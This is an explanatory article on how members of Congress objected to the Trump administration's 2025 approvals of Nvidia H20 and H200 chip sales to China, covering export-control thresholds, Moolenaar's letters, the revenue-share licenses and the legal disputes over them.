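# Congressional resistance to advanced AI chip sales to China in 2025

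## The chips, the export law and the decisions Congress objected to

In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration allowed Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to sell two of its products in China. It first allowed the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in December it allowed the H200, which has more than six times the computing power. Members of both parties in Congress objected to both decisions. The two parties had agreed for years that the United States should keep its best AI chips away from China, and many legislators still held that view after the White House abandoned it. They wrote letters, held hearings and drafted bills, including the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on chips before a sale to China. The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026, as negotiators worked on that year's defense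 bill.

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, but in 2018 Congress delegated control of exports like these to the president with no expiration date. Much of what legislators tried in 2025 and 2026 was meant to take back some of that control.

### What the chips do

An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia invented in 1999 and sold for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize what is in a photograph.

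These chips are used for training and inference, as the lawyer Joe Khawam describes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). In training, a developer builds a model by running vast datasets through it. In inference, the finished model produces answers for its users. How well a chip performs either task depends on its raw computing power and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move on and off the chip each second, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Training needs plenty of both because a developer runs a huge number of linked chips together for a long time. Bandwidth often matters more for inference, because a single query takes comparatively little calculation but the chip has to fetch data very fast to answer it.

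US export rules measure computing power as total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that grants or refuses export licenses, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

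MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Manufacturers usually count the multiplication and addition as two operations, so the advertised speed already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, and multiplying that speed by the bit length gives the chip's TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a chip that does twice as many calculations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

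Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2,368. The H20 and H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the speed of a full-strength Hopper chip as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That chip's TPP is 15,832, or 6.7 times the H20's.

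The H20 is closer to the H200 in memory bandwidth than in TPP. It moves 4.0 terabytes per second, while the H200 moves 4.8, a figure that NDTV's *Trump Okays Nvidia H200 Sales To China* took from the Institute for Progress. The H20 is therefore poor for training but respectable for inference, and Khan and colleagues call it highly competitive on price for some inference work. Whether people call the H20 obsolete or dangerous usually depends on whether they are looking at its TPP or its memory.

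Blackwell is the generation after Hopper. Its flagship in 2025, the B300, joins two processor dies in one chip. Nvidia also planned a single-die version for China, the B30A, with roughly half the performance. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* put the B30A at more than 12 times the processing power of the H20, which implies a TPP above 28,000. According to McGuire's comparison, its bandwidth is lower than the H200's.

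| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Date | Status for China at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (Hopper, weakened) | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | Announced November 2023 | BIS approved sales, for 15% of the proceeds |
| H200 (Hopper) | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Released March 2024 | Trump announced approval on December 8, for a 25% share |
| B30A (Blackwell, single die) | Above 28,000 | About 4 TB/s | Under discussion in 2025 | The administration declined to allow it |

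The H200 was a generation old when Trump approved it, but it was still in heavy use. Khan and colleagues ranked the GPU clusters on public record by computing power as of December 2025 and found that Hopper chips were the main processors in 18 of the top 20. They also estimated that the H200 delivered about 70% of the B300's training performance per dollar. Because a buyer with money can make up for a weaker chip by buying more of them, the dispute in Congress came to be about how many chips could be sold as well as which models.

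### The power Congress lent to the president

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. The president's authority over exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, comes from statutes. Congress passed the first modern grant of export control authority in 1940, covering military equipment and munitions, and extended it to civilian goods during the Second World War, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a history from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress.

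After the war Congress kept renewing the president's authority to control exports, but with expiry dates, which in principle required presidents to ask for it again. The dates did little to constrain them, because when the export law lapsed, as it did several times from 1976 on, presidents used emergency economic powers to keep the same controls in place. Apart from one ten-month renewal, the system ran under those emergency powers from 1994 to 2018.

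The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president broad authority over dual-use exports. Because that authority has no expiry date, legislators who object to how a president uses it need to pass a new statute. If the president vetoes the statute, they need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

BIS exercises the authority day to day. It keeps a list of goods that need a license, with technical thresholds for each entry, and ECRA lets it change those thresholds in a final rule without asking for public comment first. In early 2025 the entry for AI chips in data centers worked roughly like this:

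- A TPP of 4,800 or more put a chip in the most tightly controlled class, with a license requirement for destinations worldwide.
- A TPP of 1,600 or more had the same effect if the chip also had a performance density (its computing power relative to its area) of 5.92 or more.
- Below those lines, a second class reached chips bound for China and certain other countries. It began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

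Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2,400 threshold, and it scores 2,368. The February 2025 text set no limit on processor memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could keep the H20's memory fast while cutting most of its computing power. By December, McGuire counted bandwidth as a second parameter that could bar a chip from China. The H200 scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Khan and colleagues say that it exceeds the control threshold almost tenfold, but that ratio matches the 1,600 threshold instead.

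A chip over the threshold can still go to China if BIS grants a license. Under the procedure Fergusson and colleagues describe, BIS has nine days to act on an application or send it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial; a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, and then to a board of cabinet secretaries. A board member who loses the vote can appeal to the president, who has no deadline. All these steps take place inside the executive branch. Congress learns about licenses afterward, through an annual report that a 2025 law requires BIS to send.

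The outcome of an application depends heavily on the review policy. Reviewers normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial, but judge each on its merits under case-by-case review. Until January 2026, the H200 fell under a presumption of denial for China, which some lawyers describe as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). It was not a complete ban, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stated in October 2023 that the presumption left room to approve individual cases. How many exports the presumption blocks depends on the administration applying it. An administration can also replace it, as the current one did for the H200 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

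### From the April ban to the December approval

The H20 followed two rounds of BIS restrictions and Nvidia redesigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with neighboring chips at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600. A year later BIS restricted those too, and in November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20.

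In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license for China, and officials and reporters treated the requirement as a ban. This was consistent with the administration's other early steps, such as adding 42 Chinese entities to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist in March. But it also withdrew a Biden-era rule on chip sales worldwide, so its direction was less clear than the H20 decision alone suggests.

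The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia said that the Commerce Department had cleared it to resume H20 sales. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to talks with Beijing over rare earth mineral shipments. That month BIS also lifted license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Khawam sees these reversals as a notable departure from Washington's long-held position that national security controls were not up for negotiation.

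In August, BIS approved the H20 and the MI308, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, on the understanding that the US government would receive 15% of the proceeds. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get something better.

After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell models. In November the administration decided against exporting a version of Blackwell to China, and Trump said that no country other than the United States would get the most advanced chips.

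On December 8 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States, and that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. The White House said the chips, which are made in Taiwan, would pass through the United States for a security review, and the government would collect its share as an import tariff. Lawyers dispute whether either revenue share is legal. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank research note from that month, lists the H20 and H200 as approved for China and the B30A and B300 as not approved.

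Eight months after blocking the H20, the administration approved a chip with 6.7 times its computing power. Congress had not voted on any of these decisions, and ECRA did not require a vote.

### Who in Congress can act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over export control law. The Senate committee's predecessor, the Committee on Banking and Currency, wrote the report on the Export Control Act of 1949, when controls served mainly to stop foreign demand from draining scarce American goods and pushing up prices. The Banking Committee kept jurisdiction after the purpose of controls shifted to national security.

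Both committees write the law that BIS works under and oversee the bureau. After reviewing the bureau, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) concluded that no administration could make full use of export controls unless Congress acted. In November 2025, one of its subcommittees held a hearing on loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools, and the witnesses included McGuire (2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in public on December 3, 2026. A bill on chip exports normally needs the approval of these two committees before it can reach a floor vote, and their chairs can decline to take it up.

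The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, or House China committee, is far better known for its work on chips but has much less formal power. It can investigate, hold hearings, write letters and publish reports, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. Its members can introduce bills, but those go to other committees. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the committee in 2025. In an April report that year on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, the committee said the firm had access to about 30,000 H20 chips.

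Congress can also enact export provisions through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill that the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, and members try to attach many other measures to it because it is so likely to become law. The NDAA for fiscal year 1999 moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concern in Congress about technology reaching China. ECRA became law in August 2018 as part of an NDAA.

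Each Armed Services Committee drafts its own version of the bill, and each house can amend its version before passing it. Senior members of the two committees, working with party leaders, then negotiate a single text, sometimes in a formal conference and often in private talks. Leaders of other committees usually have a say on subjects their committees handle, such as export controls. Both houses then vote on that text, generally with no chance to amend it, and the president signs or vetoes the result. A chip provision that wins a vote in one house has no legal force unless the negotiators keep it. If they drop it, a member who wanted it can object only by voting against the entire defense bill.

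## Letters from the House China committee and the case for refusing the sales

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, set out the security case against the sales in three letters to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick between July 2025 and January 2026. He had supported the April ban on the H20, and he wrote the first letter on July 18, four days after Nvidia said it would apply to resume sales. He objected to selling China chips much better than those it could make for itself, and to selling so many that its total computing power came anywhere near America's, but he did not ask for an end to all chip sales.

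### The July letter on the H20

In the letter, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published, Moolenaar argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese buyers could otherwise get in useful numbers, because the controls exist to hold back China's military. Defenders of the H20 had instead compared it with the much more powerful chips that American companies buy. Moolenaar thought the H20 was a large improvement on what China could otherwise get. He wrote that it "significantly outperforms anything Chinese chipmakers like Huawei can currently produce," above all in memory.

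His best-supported claim was about memory, the H20's strong point. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* made the weaker claim that the H20 beat "the vast majority" of the AI processors Chinese firms could produce in volume.

Moolenaar also had to show that refusing the sales would not send the same orders to Huawei. He cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, and compared it with the 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to deploy that year. The ratio of 70 to 1 is rough because he took the larger number from a think tank paper and did not say which chips it covered.

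Moolenaar next argued in the letter that the H20 had already helped a Chinese competitor, writing that H20s "directly enabled" R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so it relies heavily on inference, which suits the H20. But the public evidence does not fully support his wording. When the committee released its report on DeepSeek in April, its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said only that the company had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips of all kinds. CSIS's *DeepSeek* points out that DeepSeek's own paper on V3, the model from which it built R1, lists the older H800 as the training chip. H20s may well have helped DeepSeek develop R1 from V3 and run it for users.

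Moolenaar also raised a possible breach of existing rules. The United States restricts the supply of chips for Chinese supercomputers, which it defines by their total computing power. According to press reports, Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Moolenaar thought this had almost certainly taken more than 200 petaflops (200 quadrillion calculations per second), or about 4,550 H20s, enough to meet the definition. If he was right, Tencent had built a supercomputer covered by the restrictions from chips that were individually under the export limits.

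The administration wanted the world to run on American technology, and Nvidia presented its sales to China as part of that effort. In his last argument, Moolenaar replied that AI models are part of that technology too. DeepSeek had released R1 for free, and he expected Chinese companies with plenty of H20s to train more such models and give them away until they became the global standard.

He asked for a briefing by August 8 on how Commerce would judge license applications for the H20 and similar chips. It was to cover eight topics:

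1. the licensing policy, including whether BIS would apply a presumption of denial or case-by-case review;
2. how many H20s would go to China, and to whom;
3. the reasons for the change, and what was different since the April ban;
4. measures to keep the chips from companies tied to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military;
5. how much the PLA's AI could improve if a licensed buyer's chips were diverted to it;
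6. what Nvidia and BIS were doing to monitor compliance;
7. any other pending applications for exports that would help China train or run advanced models;
8. any further changes planned to the controls on AI technology.

### How a civilian sale could help the military

Four days after the letter, Moolenaar told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that he feared "an American military defeat" caused by Chinese AI built on chips like the H20, Nextgov reported. In January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, told a congressional hearing that H200 sales would strengthen China in nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and biological warfare, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

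Chips sold to a Chinese company could help China's military in two ways. The company could buy the chips for civilian work and then hand them to the military, or let the military use them over a network. The company could also keep the chips and lawfully train a model on them, and the military could then use the model.

Most of Moolenaar's evidence concerns the second route. In his January 2026 letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026), he cites reports that PLA units had begun using DeepSeek's models in military hospitals and in offices that plan for mobilization. He also cites procurement documents and state media on tests of DeepSeek-based tools for command and intelligence work. In his August 2025 letter (House Select Committee on China, 2025), he warned that China could sell Iran drone swarms guided by a version of R1 that DeepSeek had adapted for the PLA, but he gave no example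 of such a sale.

Nvidia answered that the PLA did not need its products. "China has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications," a spokesperson said in October 2025, according to StratNews Global's *US Experts Oppose Nvidia Chip Sales To China*. Tom's Hardware raised a related objection to Moolenaar's standard of comparison, arguing that the best chip China mass-produces is a poor guide to what the military has, because the PLA can use chips that China makes only in small numbers.

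Both replies are stronger against the first route than the second. A military can probably equip its weapons from a modest domestic supply of chips, but training a large model takes many thousands of good chips working together. If the PLA gets its models from companies like DeepSeek, the relevant number is how many chips those companies have.

The second route also has a weakness. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and the PLA could download an American model released the same way. A military hospital's use of DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence of how much the PLA gained from American chips. To show that gain, the hawks would need evidence that Chinese labs could not have built comparable models without the chips.

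### A limit tied to China's own chips

Moolenaar suggested a "floating" benchmark for exports in one sentence of his July letter and developed the idea in his letter of August 25. By then the administration had moved toward licensing the H20, and Trump had talked about allowing a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Moolenaar objected to any limit set as a percentage of the best American chip's performance, because it would rise every time Nvidia improved its products, even if China had made no progress.

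He proposed a rolling technical threshold instead. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip that China could make at a commercially relevant scale. BIS would then allow exports of American chips that were at most marginally better, judged by four measures: TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed at which chips exchange data. Using four measures would make it harder for a company to design around the limit, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

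The second half of the proposal limited the total. Moolenaar worried about "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips," since a buyer can link many modest chips into a powerful system. He wanted to hold China's aggregate computing power to 10% of America's, counting both the chips China made and the ones it imported. In symbols, if *U* is American computing power and *D* is what China makes for itself, then the most that foreign suppliers could add is:

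imports ≤ 0.10 × *U* − *D*

His own figures imply a cap of 1.4 million chips, 10% of 14 million. Subtracting Huawei's 200,000 leaves room for 1.2 million imported chips, six times Huawei's output. This estimate treats every chip as equal and counts one year's chips rather than all those already installed. It still suggests that in 2025 the cap would have allowed many imports, and that the limit on each chip would have been the main restriction. As Chinese production grew, the import allowance would shrink unless American capacity grew with it. If China reached 10% with its own chips, American sales would have to stop, and refusing licenses could no longer limit the total.

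| | Presumption of denial | Moolenaar's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Where the line sits | At a performance level fixed in BIS rules | Slightly above the best chip China makes at scale |
| How the line moves | When BIS rewrites the rule | With a yearly intelligence assessment |
| Chips above the line | BIS normally refuses a license | No sale |
| Limit on total computing power | None | 10% of the US level |

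The plan was still strict enough that the H20 would presumably have failed Moolenaar's test, at least on memory, since he had written in July that the chip "far surpasses" China's capability. The H200 would have failed by a wider margin.

He wanted the same threshold for cloud services, because Chinese customers could rent access to American chips that they were not allowed to buy. He saw advantages in renting if the limits matched, since a cloud company can check who its customers are, keep records of the jobs they run, and cut off military users or anyone trying to train a frontier model. He also wanted American companies to get scarce chips before Chinese buyers, which is the central idea of the GAIN AI Act.

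Moolenaar, a China hawk, was willing to allow some chip sales partly because he accepted some of the administration's argument. In one of his July speeches, he agreed that H20 sales spread American technology and earn money that American companies can invest in the next generation of chips. If Nvidia offers a chip slightly better than Huawei's, Chinese developers have a reason to stay with Nvidia and its software, and Huawei loses customers. The committee's summary of the July letter, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), lists curbing the market share of Chinese firms among the benefits. On this view, a total ban gives up some influence for no gain, since a chip barely better than the local one adds little to what China can do.

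Politics probably mattered too. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported in September that Republican China hawks had mostly stopped short of challenging Trump over the chip deals. Democrats wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about the H20, but no Republicans joined them. Axios found one exception in Moolenaar, who was still pressing the White House in public. His technical proposal to Lutnick, full of praise for their shared goals, let him oppose the policy without attacking the president.

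Other advocates of controls were not persuaded by Moolenaar's plan. According to Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await 'diffusion rule' successor* (2025), a technology group praised it, while security advocates renewed their calls for strict prohibitions. One objection was that the plan was unlikely to keep China dependent on American chips, because China "desperately wants to avoid" such dependence.

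The plan also relied on an honest estimate of China's best chip. An administration that wanted to sell could raise the limit by overestimating Huawei's chips. Something close to this happened in December. Bloomberg reported that Huawei's gains had spurred Trump to approve H200 sales, and Moolenaar disputed in a December 12 letter that Huawei had caught up (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

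### Objections to a Blackwell chip in autumn 2025

On October 29, the day before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump said they might discuss Nvidia's "super-duper" Blackwell chip. Moolenaar responded on X that selling China Nvidia's best chip would be like giving Iran "weapons grade uranium" (Freifeld, 2025, *Republican lawmaker says don't give China Nvidia's Blackwell chip*). He wanted the chips to go to American AI companies instead.

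The chip under discussion was the single-die B30A. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that China could buy twice as many and get the same result, probably at the same price. If so, halving each chip's power would protect very little. Moolenaar had made this complaint in August about limits defined as a percentage cut in performance.

Fist and his co-authors analyzed nine export policies for 2026. They estimated that if the United States exported no powerful chips, it would have 30 times China's AI computing power. In a middling case with a small volume of exports, it would have four times as much. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A and similar chips from other American companies, China could add more computing power in 2026 than the United States. The estimates differ mostly because of how many chips China would buy, which depends on Beijing as well as Washington. Chris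 McGuire, a former State Department official, thought that approving the B30A would leave "effectively no AI chip export controls." Nvidia's spokesperson denied that the controls had given America any advantage.

Democratic senators also urged Trump to keep the restrictions, and he did not lift any at the meeting. The following week eight Republican senators, including Tom Cotton, Lindsey Graham and Jim Banks, wrote to applaud his "foresight and wisdom," Nellis reported for Reuters. They thanked him for withholding "America's most advanced semiconductors." That phrase did not cover the older H200, which Trump approved for sale to China a month later.

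### Nvidia's work with DeepSeek and the H200 rule

In January 2026 BIS put the H200 approval into a rule. Exporters had to certify that the chips would not serve military users, and buyers could not transfer the chips to such users or let them use the chips remotely. That month Moolenaar sent a letter about the shortage of memory chips (House Select Committee on China, 2026). In a longer letter on January 28, he asked whether anyone could honestly make the required certification.

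His evidence came from Nvidia records that the committee had requested. They describe Nvidia engineers helping DeepSeek get more out of the H800 through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware." Nvidia staff noted that V3 had needed only 2.788 million H800 hours for its full training. Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a product for its business customers.

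Moolenaar took the training figure as a sign that Nvidia's help had undermined the export controls, because American developers usually needed more to train a frontier model. CSIS notes that the figure covers only the final successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it or the later work of refining the model, so the comparison is less striking than it looks. The records do show that a seller can contribute skill as well as hardware, and a limit on chip performance does not restrict that help.

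In the letter, Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer and had good reason to at the time. He did not accuse the company of breaking the law. DeepSeek was on no American blacklist, and no public record connected it with the military. Evidence that the PLA used its models came later. Moolenaar thought that no exporter could reliably tell civilian customers in China from military ones, because the country's policy of military-civil fusion directs civilian technology toward military use and its laws oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence.

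He asked Commerce for guidance on checks that would "effectively and reliably" keep military users from the kind of access that the PLA had gained through DeepSeek. He wanted the rule strictly enforced "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports" to China altogether. This was a harder line than he had taken in August, when he proposed allowing some chips based on their performance. If his account of Chinese companies was right, no buyer could meet the standard he now wanted. He could call for the rule's enforcement without asking Trump to reverse the approval.

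In the letter, Moolenaar also asked Commerce to write rules on the use of Chinese AI models in American industries, citing tests in which R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing. He requested a briefing on these issues by February 13.

### What Commerce answered and what it had to answer

Commerce is not known to have published a reply to the July letter, though its officials may have briefed the committee privately. BIS still approved the H20 in August.

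Lutnick discussed the H200 conditions publicly at a hearing on February 10, three days before the January letter's deadline. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that he called the license terms "very detailed" and said Nvidia "must live with" them. When a legislator asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on use, he deferred to Trump. Reuters had reported the week before that Nvidia had not agreed to some of the proposed conditions, including one on checking who its customers were.

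A letter from a committee chairman is a request, but it carries more weight than one from an ordinary member because the House has delegated its investigative power to committees and their chairs. A 2017 Justice Department opinion holds that the executive branch may answer individual members at its discretion. A chairman who gets no answer still needs a subpoena to create a duty that a court might enforce.

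The committee can subpoena testimony and documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025), and its own *Rules of the Select Committee* let Moolenaar, as chair, issue subpoenas without a vote. In the July and January letters he asked for briefings instead, and in the August letter he only offered to help BIS develop his plan.

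Even a subpoena has limits against a cabinet department. If someone refuses to comply, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the person must obey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). But the executive branch controls the prosecution, and the president can claim executive privilege over his deliberations, though a court may overrule the claim.

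Congress can also get licensing records through the export law, ECRA, which requires Commerce to make license applications and related information available when the chair or senior minority member of a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" asks (U.S. Code, 2019). The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees plainly qualify. The House China committee's claim is less certain because it can investigate but has no authority over export legislation, and Moolenaar did not invoke the clause in any of the three letters. The senior Democrats on the other two committees invoked it in December 2025, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025). A committee cannot publish confidential records it receives this way unless its full membership decides that secrecy would harm the national interest.

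BIS has been slow with such requests before. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in *Chairman McCaul Slams Commerce Department for Withholding Documents* that a November 2020 request for licensing data had produced one small batch of documents in May 2021 and nothing after that.

The reporting law that Trump signed on August 19, 2025 makes some disclosure automatic, but it would not cover many of the sales that worried Moolenaar. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) explains that the annual report includes only applications whose recipient is in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, and on one of two BIS lists of restricted companies or military users. DeepSeek was on neither list when Nvidia was helping it, so an application to sell it chips would not have appeared in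 the report.

Moolenaar's second question in July 2025 was how many chips would go to China, and to whom. A year later, Congress had only part of the answer for the H200. At a hearing on July 14, 2026, Kessler confirmed that Chinese companies had bought some but did not say how many, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Legis1's account of the same hearing put the approved licenses at about $10 billion and reported Kessler as saying that very few chips had shipped under them.

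## The objection to licenses granted for a share of revenue

A legislator could think the H20 was safe to sell and still object to the government charging for permission to sell it. Export controls exist to protect national security, so in principle a license should depend on how dangerous the sale is. In August 2025 Trump also made the H20 licenses depend on a payment. Critics in both parties thought this was unwise and possibly illegal.

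### The 15% arrangement

Trump said he had first wanted 20% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China and settled for 15%, Fortune (2025) reported. He called the chip "obsolete," so in his view the country was collecting money for a sale that did little harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said other industries might see something similar, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025).

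Moolenaar said there were "questions about the legal basis" for taking a share of the revenue. He also told Axios that the government should not set a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses" for technology that would improve China's AI. Under a revenue share, refusing a license costs the Treasury money. The loss is largest for the most powerful chips, which sell for the most and also worry security officials the most. Peter Harrell, who served on Biden's National Security Council, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the deal created "perverse budgetary incentives."

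An administration that can charge for licenses could also have a reason to restrict goods that pose little danger, so that it can sell permission to export them. Bessent's talk of other industries made this concern harder to dismiss.

Democrats were blunter than Moolenaar. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that chip controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." On August 15 six Democratic senators asked Trump to reverse the decision, writing that the deal "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws," according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. The six included the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, and the senior Democrats on the Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Banking committees.

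In November, Krishnamoorthi and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the administration from charging for export licenses (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump's Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme*, 2025). Kamlager-Dove said the law already prohibited the charge. A new ban might have settled arguments about that law's wording, but Trump could have vetoed it.

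### The senators' letter and the smuggling case

On December 8, 2025, hours before Trump approved the sale of H200s to China, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that smuggled Nvidia chips there. The network had exported at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and the department had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology. Its statement called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and quoted the US attorney for Houston's district, who warned that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology."

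Four days later, seven Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts led the letter, and Schumer, Andy Kim, Ron Wyden, Michael Bennet, Tim Kaine and Elissa Slotkin also signed. The senators contrasted the Justice Department's warning with the president's decision and asked Lutnick whether he agreed with the prosecutors.

They also objected to "the appearance of corruption and insider access," citing press reports of a private meeting, personal lobbying by Jensen Huang and an Nvidia donation to the ballroom Trump was building at the White House. They argued that the public should know "whether and how corporate influence may have shaped" the decision, though they did not say that anyone had bought it.

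The letter contained 12 questions, with answers due by December 19. The senators asked how many H200s the administration would approve and over what period, and which statutes allowed the 25% charge. They asked whether Commerce would license a sale to DeepSeek, how it would keep the chips from military users, and whether American buyers would get first claim on scarce supplies. They also asked whether other departments had reviewed the decision, what position each had taken, and when Lutnick or his senior officials had spoken to Huang. Another question was how the approval would affect allies' willingness to keep their own controls. An ally may be reluctant to make its companies give up sales that Washington allows for a fee.

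White House spokesman Kush Desai rejected the comparison with smuggling, saying there was "an obvious difference" between smuggling chips to unknown buyers and exporting them to named users after security inspections, according to The Greek Courier (2025). Nvidia said that every H200 sale would still need a license and that the number sold to China would be small compared with the number it had sold to American customers.

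Desai was right that a licensed sale gives the government information and control that it lacks when chips are smuggled. Prosecuting people who export without a license is also consistent with granting licenses to others. But the prosecutors had described a danger from China having the chips at all, which a license does not remove. Their statement is weaker evidence on the policy question, however, because a department announcing a prosecution has every reason to stress how serious the crime was.

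In March 2026 a Republican, Jim Banks of Indiana, joined Warren in asking Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's denials of smuggling had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's licenses, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The Justice Department had just charged three men tied to Super Micro, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, in a much larger smuggling case.

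Huang testified privately to two House committees on December 1, 2026. He accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China and said the administration had solicited the ballroom donation, according to *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026) put the donation at $25 million. The press had reported the donation by late October 2025, about six weeks before the H200 approval. This evidence supports the senators' complaint about appearances but does not show that the donation changed the decision.

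### The legal case against the payments

The simplest legal argument is based on a sentence in ECRA, the 2018 export control law: "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (govinfo). The lawyer Vivian Dong argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that a percentage of revenue is such a fee, because companies pay it on the same sales that the license authorizes. Trump's description of the H20 deal supports her argument, since he said that if he was going to approve the sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something."

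The government could reply that Congress meant to forbid only charges for handling paperwork. The surrounding text gives this reading some support, because it is about how quickly and openly Commerce should process applications. But it would be strange for Congress to forbid a small processing fee and allow the same office to demand 15% of the revenue.

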